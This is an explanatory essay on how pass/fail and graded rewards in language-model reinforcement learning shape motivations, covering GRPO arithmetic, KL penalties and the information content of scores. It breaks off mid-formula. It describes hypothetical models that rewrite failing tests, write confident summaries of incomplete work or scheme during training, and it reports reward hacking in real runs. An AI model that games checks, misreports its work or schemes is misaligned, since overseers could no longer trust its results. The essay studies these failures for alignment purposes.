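# How pass/fail rewards and graded reward scores shape a model's motivations

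## How a model's attempts are scored in training

Reinforcement learning is the stage of a language model's training in which the model writes its own answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. During reinforcement learning, the only feedback the model gets is a numerical score, without an example of a good response.

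Developers mostly score a model's attempts with either a pass/fail verdict from a program, such as whether code passed its tests, or a graded score from a judge. The judge is usually a neural network trained to imitate preferences, and sometimes a person. Both methods push the model towards whatever scores well, which is not always what the developers intended. What the model ends up aiming at therefore depends partly on which differences between attempts affect the score.

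### One episode, from prompt to update

An episode is one complete attempt by the model at a prompt or task, scored at the end. The prompt might be a competition problem, a bug report or a request for a poem. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next, so its responses to the same prompt vary. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training changes the policy by changing the network's weights.

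The standard method in current work on reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A later paper from the company, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a large run in detail. At each step the system took 32 questions, and the policy wrote 16 responses to each. A program scored every response. The algorithm then turned the scores into advantages. An advantage is a response's reward minus a baseline, and GRPO uses the average of the group as the baseline and rescales the result:

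advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 responses to a maths problem are right, and right responses score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in right responses more likely and those in wrong responses less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio, which keeps any single update from going too far.

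A response's score therefore matters only relative to the other scores in its group. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. A single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of about +3.87. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages in groups like this one, where nearly all the responses get the same score. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but he notes that this puts less weight on hard problems that the model solves only occasionally, which may be the ones it has most to learn from.

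Graded scores go through the same arithmetic and come out more spread. Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 get advantages of about +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57, so the algorithm favours the best response over a merely decent one. A pass mark of 0.5 would have made the top three identical. (The next section counts this difference in bits.)

GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *PaperGym* (2026) notes. If the final answer is right, training reinforces a sound reasoning step no more than a lucky guess or a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

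Many versions of the objective carry one more term, the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. The system keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference policy, and compares how likely each of the two was to write the responses that the policy produced. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own responses. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the whole objective for a pass/fail reward in one line, which in words is

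expected score − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy

where the score is 0 or 1 and β (beta) sets the price of drifting. With a large β the policy gives up some reward to stay near its old habits, and with β close to zero it goes wherever the score leads.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy has shrunk. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient, β, at 0.04. The run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to recent changes. According to Lambert, many reasoning runs now turn the penalty off entirely, and *Reasoning Curriculum* does so to encourage exploration. This makes sense if the scorer can be trusted. A learned judge is reliable mainly on text similar to its training data, which is a reason to keep the policy close to the reference policy. A program that compares two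 numbers stays just as accurate when the surrounding text becomes strange. But if the program has a flaw and the penalty is off, nothing restrains a policy that has found the flaw.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest scorer is a checker, a program that scores a response by a fixed rule. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run, the model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a set place, such as a box, so that the program could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, the system ran the model's code against test cases written in advance. A second rule, weighted equally with correctness, rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the right tags. Checkers use little compute and score consistently, but they ignore everything outside the rule, so a maths solution with a gap in its reasoning still passes if the final answer is correct.

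A reward model is a network trained on human or AI preference judgements to give a response a numerical score, s. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the network so that preferred responses tend to score higher. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))). This depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

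The rater can also be a language model. To build its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier language models judge each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled at random, and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. The team also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the whole dataset, which came to 66,000 pairs. It took these precautions because judges are known to favour responses for their position or length, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would have learned to do the same.

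A rater can also score a response directly, without comparing it to another response or using a reward model, as when a user clicks thumbs-up in a chat window. But people are far too slow to do this inside the training loop. The *DeepSeek-R1* run took 10,400 steps at 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million scored responses. A reward model avoids this problem by learning from a limited number of human judgements, then scoring as many responses as training needs.

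Language models that act as judges can also score attempts fast enough to keep up with training, and much recent work gives them a rubric. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a judge assesses each one, and the system combines the results into a single number. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge mark every criterion from 0 to 4, rescales the marks to between 0 and 1, and takes an average weighted by importance. Each mark is still the judge's opinion, so this method is not a checker, although it resembles one. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, not to achieve the aim the rubric stands for.

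### From human feedback to verifiable rewards

In the first years of chat assistants, reinforcement learning on language models was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the attempts. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for an alternative that keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that earlier work had already done this for maths. It extended the method to other checkable tasks, such as following instructions when a program can check the result, and made it part of training a general-purpose model.

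DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model from the run described above, came two months later. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, on rule-based rewards, with no example solutions beforehand. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also explains why the team did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks. The team had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy exploits flaws in the score to earn high marks without doing what people wanted. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the pipeline.

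The paper's evidence for this comes from a neighbouring case. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, was trained on the helpfulness reward model, and the team saw the reward climb while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This shows a policy gaming a helpfulness score, but it doesn't test a reward model built to judge maths. DeepSeek had used one of those a year earlier, when *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model and reached 51.7% on the MATH benchmark, better than any open model of up to 70 billion parameters in its comparison. But responses in that run were limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with 32,768 and later 65,536 for R1-Zero. The paper also warned that an old reward model might not be enough to supervise a policy that had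 since changed, and it tested retraining the reward model between rounds. DeepSeek's argument therefore rests mostly on the words "large-scale". Reward models can work on reasoning, but unlike an answer key, they become less reliable as the policy changes.

*Reasoning Curriculum* credits the popularity of GRPO partly to R1's success, and in 2026 *PaperGym* called verifiable rewards the dominant approach to training models for reasoning after pretraining. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, says these rewards fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify whether the result is correct.

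Current training therefore combines several sources of reward. The final stage of R1's training already did this. Rules scored the maths, code and logic prompts, reward models scored the general ones, and a further term rewarded reasoning in the right language. *DEEPRUBRIC* supplements its rubric average with separate rewards for format, citation quality and the use of search tools. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several systems that pair code checks with model judgements, and cites recent technical reports as a sign that rubrics, learned judges and programs all have a place in large-scale training.

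### Format and source

The move from RLHF to RLVR replaced graded scores with binary ones and judgement with programs. These two changes are independent of each other.

| | A program decides | Someone's judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward (pass or fail) | Whether the code passed all its tests | A user's thumbs-up |
| Graded score (many values) | The running time of the code | A reward model's score |

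Most comparisons between verifiable rewards and human feedback use the top left and bottom right cells, which differ in both the format of the score and its source. If models trained in these two ways turn out differently, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether the format or the source was the cause.

DeepSeek-R1's training used binary and graded scores from programs, and binary and graded judgements. A program scored accuracy as pass or fail. The language reward, also computed by a program, was the share of words in the target language, which can take any value from 0 to 1. For safety, the team assembled 106,000 prompts with responses judged "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The helpfulness reward model gave graded judgements. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also defines verifiable rewards by their source. They come from a program,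 which may run a unit test or compute an F1 score, a fraction that measures how far an answer overlaps with a reference.

The distinction between the columns is not always clear. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from labels that a rule had produced by checking answers, so its graded scores came from a network trained only on correctness. And a person chose the tests in every test suite. The columns differ in how a response is scored during training. A fixed rule scores it on the left, while on the right the score depends on a judgment that the response can influence.

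### Three models with the same training record

Here, a motivation means a pattern in the model that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain result. This definition follows *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, which calls such a pattern an "X-seeker", where X is the result. The definition describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has feelings or that the network contains a distinct mechanism for each motivation. A motivation can be as simple as the essay's example, that an opening bracket in code should have a closing one after it.

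The comparison uses three imaginary models. The task-seeker wants to do the task as its developers intended, the check-seeker wants to pass the check, and the rater-pleaser wants to please the rater. "Wants" is shorthand for the definition above.

All three models might be given a routine exercise, such as writing a function that converts dates from one format to another, with a set of tests to check it. Writing a correct function completes the task, is the easiest way to pass the tests, and will please a rater who reads the code. So all three models write roughly the same function and get the same score. The update formula contains the probabilities of the tokens and the advantage, but no term for the reason behind the response, so the update strengthens whatever pattern produced those tokens. After a thousand such episodes, all three models would have excellent training records, and nobody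 could tell from the records which model was which.

Suppose that after training, a user asks for the same function inside an old program that has no tests, and some of the stored dates are malformed. The task-seeker handles the malformed dates. The check-seeker has no tests to pass, and its training gives it little reason to look for bad dates. If the program did have a failing test, it might rewrite the test instead of fixing the code. The rater-pleaser may fix the dates if the user is likely to notice, and otherwise write a confident summary of incomplete work. These predictions are guesses about caricatures, but they differ enough that a developer who knew which model training had produced would supervise it accordingly.

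Training does not always reward the three equally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that when a score has flaws, the intended motivation generally does not earn the most reward. For example, a task-seeker that cares only about passing correct tests earns less than a model that will also satisfy erroneous ones. Which episodes put the task-seeker at a disadvantage depends on the kind of score the developers chose.

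The reward-seeker is a more general character that chooses actions because it expects them to score highly, regardless of who or what scores them. It would behave like the check-seeker on coding prompts and like the rater-pleaser on chat prompts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis about trained models because the goal is simple and pursued for its own sake. The essay on behavioral selection adds the schemer, which performs well in training to further its own long-term goal.

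A real model is unlikely to be a pure case of any of these. The same essay allows for combinations of motivations that become active in different contexts. It cites an Anthropic experiment that produced a model that cared about reward hacking when writing code but behaved well in conversation.

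## How many bits each kind of score carries

If everyone knows in advance what a score will be, the score teaches nothing. Information theory measures how much news a score brings in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a score is the average number of bits it delivers. For a pass/fail score on a task that the model passes with probability p, it is

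H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail score carries at most 1 bit per attempt when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. Swapping the pass and failure rates gives the same result, so a model that passes only 1% of the time also gets at most 0.08 bits per attempt. Training may extract less than these amounts.

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits, while a failure carries only about 0.014. The average per attempt is low because nearly every attempt fails. GRPO similarly weights each response with the rarer outcome more heavily, whether that outcome is a pass or a failure. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a share p of a group's responses is right, each right response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

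### Adding up a training run

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this kind of counting to explain one of its results. LoRA trains a small add-on to a network and leaves the original weights alone. In reinforcement learning, it matched full training even when the add-on was as small as the method allows. One run used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for the 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million adjustable numbers, so it had plenty of room for that information. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied 5.3 million bits.

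For each attempt, the algorithm works out which changes to the weights would make that response more likely, then multiplies those changes by the advantage. The first step uses only the response, so the update depends on the reward only through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward. Researchers still dispute whether the gradient, which has one number for every weight, carries more bits than the score. Thinking Machines applies the log₂ B limit only to this family of algorithms, since a method that also learned to predict its surroundings could learn much more from an episode.

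Both totals are probably too high. If the model had passed 90% of the time throughout the MATH run, the ceiling would have been 150,000 bits. Attempts at the same problem also give overlapping information. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through the dispute with a toy model, shows that K attempts at a question with one right answer carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits between them. If the attempts give K different answers, at most one is right, so only K + 1 patterns of passes and failures are possible. There are even fewer when several attempts give the same answer. Under this bound, the MATH run supplied at most about 50,000 bits in one pass through the problems, and R1-Zero's run would have supplied at most 1.4 million if all its questions had one right answer. The bound doesn't apply to programming tasks, where many different programs can pass.

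Even the higher totals are tiny next to those in pretraining, according to Toby Ord's comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking out one token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already predicts text well learns less from each token, and Ord puts the figure for most of pretraining at about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token attempt ends in a single verdict, which provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long agentic task takes a million tokens and still ends in one verdict.

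Ord suggests that this shortage will limit the breadth of what models learn from reinforcement learning. It can greatly improve a model on the tasks it trains on, but he expects it to add fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. He cautions that the numbers are an upper limit on what a model could learn rather than a measure of what it does learn, and that plenty of the text used in pretraining is of little value.

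Pass/fail verdicts also carry the least information when a model has the most to learn. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the right answer. Showing it that answer supplies log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. Telling it whether one of its own attempts was right supplies about 0.0002 bits on average, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong". If each tenfold improvement takes roughly the same amount of computing, as scaling laws for pretraining suggest, then most of the training needed to make the model competent happens while its pass rate is so low that verdicts carry almost no information. This is a good reason to start reinforcement learning from a model that can already do the task some of the time, and to pick tasks it passes about half the time.

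### What a finer number adds

Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits per attempt from a graded score, even though a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32.

The useful information in a score is its mutual information with quality, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about how good the response is. This differs from the score's entropy. A judge who rolled a ten-sided die for each response would produce scores with 3.3 bits of entropy but no information about quality. Noise increases a score's entropy and reduces its mutual information with quality.

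The simplest case to calculate is one where the score equals the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves. The information is then

½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

where the ratio divides the variance of quality by the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, the score carries half a bit. A ratio of 3 gives one bit and a ratio of 15 gives two. So for a graded score to carry as much as a flawless checker does at a 50% pass rate, its correlation with true quality has to be about 0.87. Extra decimal places don't help, because they only record the error more precisely.

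Noise also reduces the information in a comparison. Suppose a rater sees two responses, either of which is equally likely to be better, and picks the better one 75% of the time. The choice has 1 bit of entropy, but 0.81 bits of that come from the rater's mistakes, which leaves 0.19 bits about which response was better. At that rate, it takes more than five comparisons to supply one bit. A rater who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits per comparison, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies 0.03. A checker's mistakes have the same effect. At a 50% pass rate, a checker that gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time in each direction supplies 0.71 bits about whether the response was correct.

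Averaging several ratings reduces the noise if their errors are independent. Four independent ratings, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, average to a score with a ratio of 4, which raises the information from 0.5 bits to 1.16. Asking the same language model four times adds less information because its ratings share the same biases.

Rubrics lose information when their marks are combined. Ten criteria, each marked from 0 to 4, could supply up to 23 bits. Averaging them with equal weights leaves only 41 possible scores, so the score used in training carries at most 5.4 bits. Two responses with opposite strengths can get the same score. One way around this is to score parts of an attempt separately. *sft v rl* points out that a pass/fail mark on every token would raise the ceiling from one bit per attempt to one bit per token, though this would require a person or system that could tell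 which tokens were good.

### A reward model's fixed stock of judgements

A reward model computes its finely graded score for each new response from what it learned in pretraining and from a fixed set of labels. No rater looks at the new response, so even a million more episodes add nothing to that set.

The labels contain little information. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons, which can carry at most 66,000 bits. If the judge had been right 75% of the time, they would have carried about 12,500 bits. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear margin, so its judge probably did better than that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that if a system builds its reward function from a designer's k-bit message, the function can contain no more than k bits about what the designer wants. The paper argues that conveying enough to guarantee safe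 behaviour would take an impractically large number of bits.

Pretraining softens this limit considerably. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including reviews, corrections and arguments about what makes a good answer. It may already contain something close to the raters' standard, in which case the labels only need to pick that standard out from others, and a few thousand bits can be enough. But pretraining ends before the first episode, so the information it provides is also part of the fixed stock.

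Throughout training, the policy keeps getting bits from the reward model about how it scores responses. At first, these bits mostly reflect what the raters wanted. Once the policy has learned most of that, a growing share of what is left to learn concerns the reward model's errors. The supply of information about what raters want grows only if someone collects new labels, ideally on the responses that the policy now produces.

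An answer key also contains a fixed amount of information. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it takes about 10 bits to write down, and checking thousands of attempts against it can't reveal more than that about the answer. A checker's advantage over a reward model is that it doesn't have to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses. With code, the checker can also produce facts that nobody wrote down beforehand, because running a new program shows what it does.

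### When each signal stops

With pass/fail scores, the chance that G independent attempts all get the same verdict, and so teach GRPO nothing, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With a pass rate of 0.9 and groups of eight attempts, every attempt passes in about 43% of groups, and those groups produce no update. Larger groups help, but only a little once the model nearly always passes.

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 with no update | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
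|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

In real runs, more groups are unanimous than the formula predicts from the average pass rate. If a model always solves one prompt and never solves another, every group of four will be unanimous, but the formula predicts only 12.5% from their average pass rate of 0.5. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that variation between prompts can only raise the share of unanimous groups. They also logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Based on the model's accuracy before training, about 32% of the groups should have produced no update. The actual share was 69%, and most of those groups had failed unanimously.

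A graded score would have ranked many of these responses. Two wrong answers can be wrong by different amounts, and eight correct solutions can differ in clarity or speed. Engineers recommend continuous rewards for this reason. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the model earned its task reward only if its answer matched the reference exactly. With groups of four, no response matched, so the task reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. The paper advises anyone training on a single graphics processor to use a continuous reward such as the F1 overlap score.

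Verma reached the same advice after a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. He compares a binary reward to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them, where a model gets no indication of which way to move, and a continuous reward to a ramp. He recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because the average reward can't show whether training has stalled. It can also make a working run look stalled. When he trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, and he had written the order to kill the run before realising that the model was learning steadily from the rest. He accepts a binary reward where the task is pass or fail and the model already succeeds sometimes. He also warns that a graded reward is easier to game when it measures something other than the goal.

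A program can compute a continuous reward, such as an F1 score or the share of tests that a piece of code passes, without a judge. Someone could therefore accept every argument for continuous rewards without using a reward model.

Pass/fail rewards can also provide a training signal when every response in a group fails. Nie and colleagues kept the pass/fail reward but stopped subtracting the group's average score, giving every right response +1 and every wrong one −1. When a whole group fails, this makes all of the sampled responses less likely, and they prove that it raises the chance of at least one success in a later group. With groups of four, accuracy rose from 25.5% before training to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the usual method. With groups of eight, it reached 85.8%, compared with 81.7% for the usual method. These were short runs on one easy benchmark, so the exact gaps may not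 carry over. But they show that the pass/fail scores already contained much of the missing signal, and that subtracting the group average had removed it.

Graded scores have the opposite weakness, because they rarely stop producing updates. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, when the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.3, the Gaussian formula gives 1.66 bits per score. Later, when all the responses are good and the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.05, it gives 0.16 bits. The updates don't shrink to match, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two responses with scores of 0.901 and 0.899 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0. Graded scores therefore keep producing full-sized updates, based mostly on error, when a pass/fail check would produce none.

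Random errors tend to cancel out over many episodes and mainly waste computing. But a reward model's errors are often systematic. If it slightly overrates long answers, it does so every time, and the effect adds up. So a graded score's ability to rank eight acceptable responses helps only if the ranking reflects something the developers care about.

### Few bits about the right thing

Reinforcement learning works much better than you would expect from how little information it supplies, probably because most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with solving problems. To predict a page of text, a model has to learn its spelling, its tone and which of several equally good words the writer happened to choose. Very little of that affects whether the model can solve an equation. A pass/fail verdict supplies only one bit, but that bit is entirely about whether the solution is correct.

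Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make and test a version of this argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. When a model learns by imitating a worked solution, nothing in the solution marks which features matter, so the model has to absorb all of them. When it learns from scored attempts, the features that affect the score vary with it, while the influence of irrelevant features cancels out over repeated attempts. If this is right, reinforcement learning should need far less of the network's capacity than imitation.

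Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K while allowing only 13 numbers to change. These take up 26 bytes, so training could store at most 208 bits in them. With an exact-match reward, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

The 15-point gain should be discounted somewhat. Morris and colleagues also report a baseline of 88.2% on GSM8K for the same model before this training, so part of the improvement may come from presenting answers in the expected way. They add that models from this family may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Because 208 bits is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, the training must have switched on an ability that was largely there already.

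This answers Ord's worry about efficiency only if the score measures what the developers want. The one bit from a passed test is just as free of noise, and just as easy to learn from, when the code passed for the wrong reason. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) treats what information a learning system should seek and retain as a separate question from how it should get that information. For a model's motivations, the choice of information matters more than the number of bits. A few hundred bits can redirect a model, and the new direction depends on which differences between attempts those bits describe.

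## Which differences between motivations a score can separate

Training on a score can make one motivation more common than another only if the two earn different scores on average. A simple model shows why. Suppose a policy is a mixture of motivations. At the start of each episode it picks one at random, and that motivation writes the response. A motivation's share is the probability that the policy picks it. If motivation k has share w_k and earns an average reward of R_k, the policy's average reward is

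w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + …

If training moves a small share ε from motivation B to motivation A, the average reward changes by ε(R_A − R_B). An algorithm that increases the average reward therefore moves share towards whichever motivation earns more. If both earn the same, moving share between them leaves the average unchanged, so the score does not push training towards either one.

Two motivations, A and B, can earn the same average score but differ on particular kinds of prompt. A might score higher on coding prompts and B in conversation. If the network can tell these prompts apart, training can raise A's share on coding prompts and B's share in conversation. The two are therefore completely tied only if they score the same on every kind of prompt that the network can distinguish.

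A real network need not act on just one motivation per episode, since several patterns can affect the same token. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* measures a pattern's influence by how much the model's action probabilities would change without it. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that this whole approach leaves out reflection. A model that reasons about its own goals might change them for reasons unrelated to the score. Real selection is also less precise than in the mixture model, which credits each motivation with exactly the reward it earned.

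### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual training objective is the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If nothing limited what the network could represent, the policy that maximises it would be

best probability of a response = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives β log(best probability / starting probability) + β log Z. Putting this back into the objective makes the starting probabilities cancel, and for any policy q the objective becomes

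β log Z − β × KL divergence of q from the best policy

The first term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy does as well.

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

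Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes a way to sample from the best policy. The method draws a response from the starting model and accepts or rejects it at random, with a lower chance of acceptance the further its score falls below the best possible. It repeats this until it accepts a response. With a pass/fail score, it accepts every pass and accepts a failure with probability exp(−1/β).

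A pass/fail reward gives every passing response the same score, so under the best policy with a KL penalty, the relative odds of any two passing responses are the same as in the starting model. If the starting model wrote one correct solution twice as often as another, the best policy does too. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result for very small β (the weight on the KL penalty) the "filtered model", meaning the starting model without its failures. Without the penalty, infinitely many policies would earn a perfect score, including one that always writes the same correct answer. The penalty favors the one closest to the starting model. So where two motivations both lead to passing responses, their relative odds stay as pretraining and earlier fine-tuning set them.

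A graded score can change those odds. If one response scores d higher than another, the best policy multiplies their relative odds by exp(d/β). Only the ratio of d to β matters, so multiplying the rewards and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.28. With the 0.001 used in *DeepSeek-R1*, it multiplies them by about 22,000. These figures are for the best policy. A real run stops before reaching it, and GRPO's rescaling changes the effective size of the gap. But the figures show that when the penalty is weak, a tiny difference in a reward model's scores can greatly shift the odds between two responses.

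The pass/fail case is less sensitive to β because once nearly every response passes, there is little left to gain. Dymetman calculates that a β of about 0.23 is enough to raise a model's pass rate from 10% to 90%. At a β of 0.04, the best policy almost never fails.

In the simplest version of the model in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a well-tuned bundle of narrower motivations can all earn the maximum reward. If they write the same responses in training, they get the same scores, so neither pass/fail nor graded scoring can separate them.

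### A worked example

Suppose a model with motivation A passes 92% of the time and a model with motivation B passes 90%. This example is made up and does not come from a published source. An observer who knows both pass rates starts by assuming that a model is equally likely to have either motivation, then watches its scores until the odds favor one motivation by 20 to 1.

Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.92/0.90, or 1.02. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.10/0.08, or 1.25, so it takes about ten passes to cancel one failure. If the model does have motivation A, the average evidence per episode is

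0.92 ln(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.0024 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the observer needs about 1,260 episodes. Even then, roughly one observer in ten would lean towards B by chance.

Suppose a judge gives graded scores instead. The scores for each motivation follow a bell curve with the same spread, and A's average is 0.3 standard deviations above B's. The evidence per episode is 0.3²/2, or 0.045 nats, so about 67 episodes are enough.

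The graded score separates A and B faster here because of the size of the gap the example assumed. If their graded scores differed by only 0.067 standard deviations, the graded score would be about as slow as the pass/fail one. If the two motivations pass equally often, each pass or failure multiplies the odds by exactly 1, so the observer would still be at even odds after a million pass/fail episodes.

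### Detection and selection

The evidence available to an observer grows with the square of the gap between two motivations, but the pressure that training puts on them grows only in proportion to it. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is 0.3, so a gap of 0.02 in pass rates is about 0.067 standard deviations. The graded gap of 0.3 is 4.5 times as large and pushes 4.5 times as hard, yet it supplies 19 times as much evidence per episode. (The square of 4.5 is 20. The exact ratio is slightly lower because pass/fail scores don't follow a bell curve.)

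This matters most for small gaps. If the pass rates were 90.2% and 90.0%, the pressure would fall to a tenth of what it was, but the observer would need about 134,000 episodes instead of 1,260. A team that tests a model on a few hundred prompts would not detect the difference. Chance also affects training, and in a short run it could easily outweigh such weak pressure. But training uses far more episodes than a typical evaluation, and the pressure adds up over all of them.

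How much a small gap in pass rates can shift a model toward one motivation also depends on whether training can fix the failures without changing the motivation. If it can, as when A and B sometimes mistype a date format, the best policy removes the failures of both. With initial pass rates of 0.92 for A and 0.90 for B, the odds of A to B rise from 1 to at most 0.92/0.90, or about 1.02, and after that both motivations always pass.

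Suppose instead that the failures are part of the motivation. On a task with a wrong test, a task-seeker fails because it is doing what the developers intended, and training can't fix this without making it act like a check-seeker. Selection then has to act on whole motivations. If the KL penalty applies to changes in their shares, then by the same derivation as before, training multiplies each share by a factor proportional to exp(average reward / β). A gap of 0.02 in average reward multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring motivation by 1.65 when β is 0.04 and by about 485 million when β is 0.001. Wrong tests can therefore change a model's motivations much more than an equal number of careless mistakes.

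### Why ties don't stay ties

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it could reach any distribution. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps and may never get there, and it doesn't keep the relative odds of passing responses fixed along the way.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. The probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its logit, a rule known as softmax. The gradient of the average score with respect to a response's logit is

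probability of the response × (its score − average score)

Two passing responses get the same score, but training reinforces the more probable one more often because it appears in more episodes. Its logit therefore rises faster, and its odds relative to the other response increase.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simulation small enough to track the probability of every output. Three of the possible outputs are correct and earn the same reward. During GRPO training, the correct output that was most likely at the start becomes increasingly likely relative to the other two, until it has nearly all the probability.

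The same thing happens when one of the passing responses is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a policy with three possible responses, of which one is correct, one is an accepted error (it passes the check but fails the task) and one fails the check. Writing p for the total pass rate, the logarithm of the odds of the accepted error against the correct response changes at the rate

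(1 − p) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct response)

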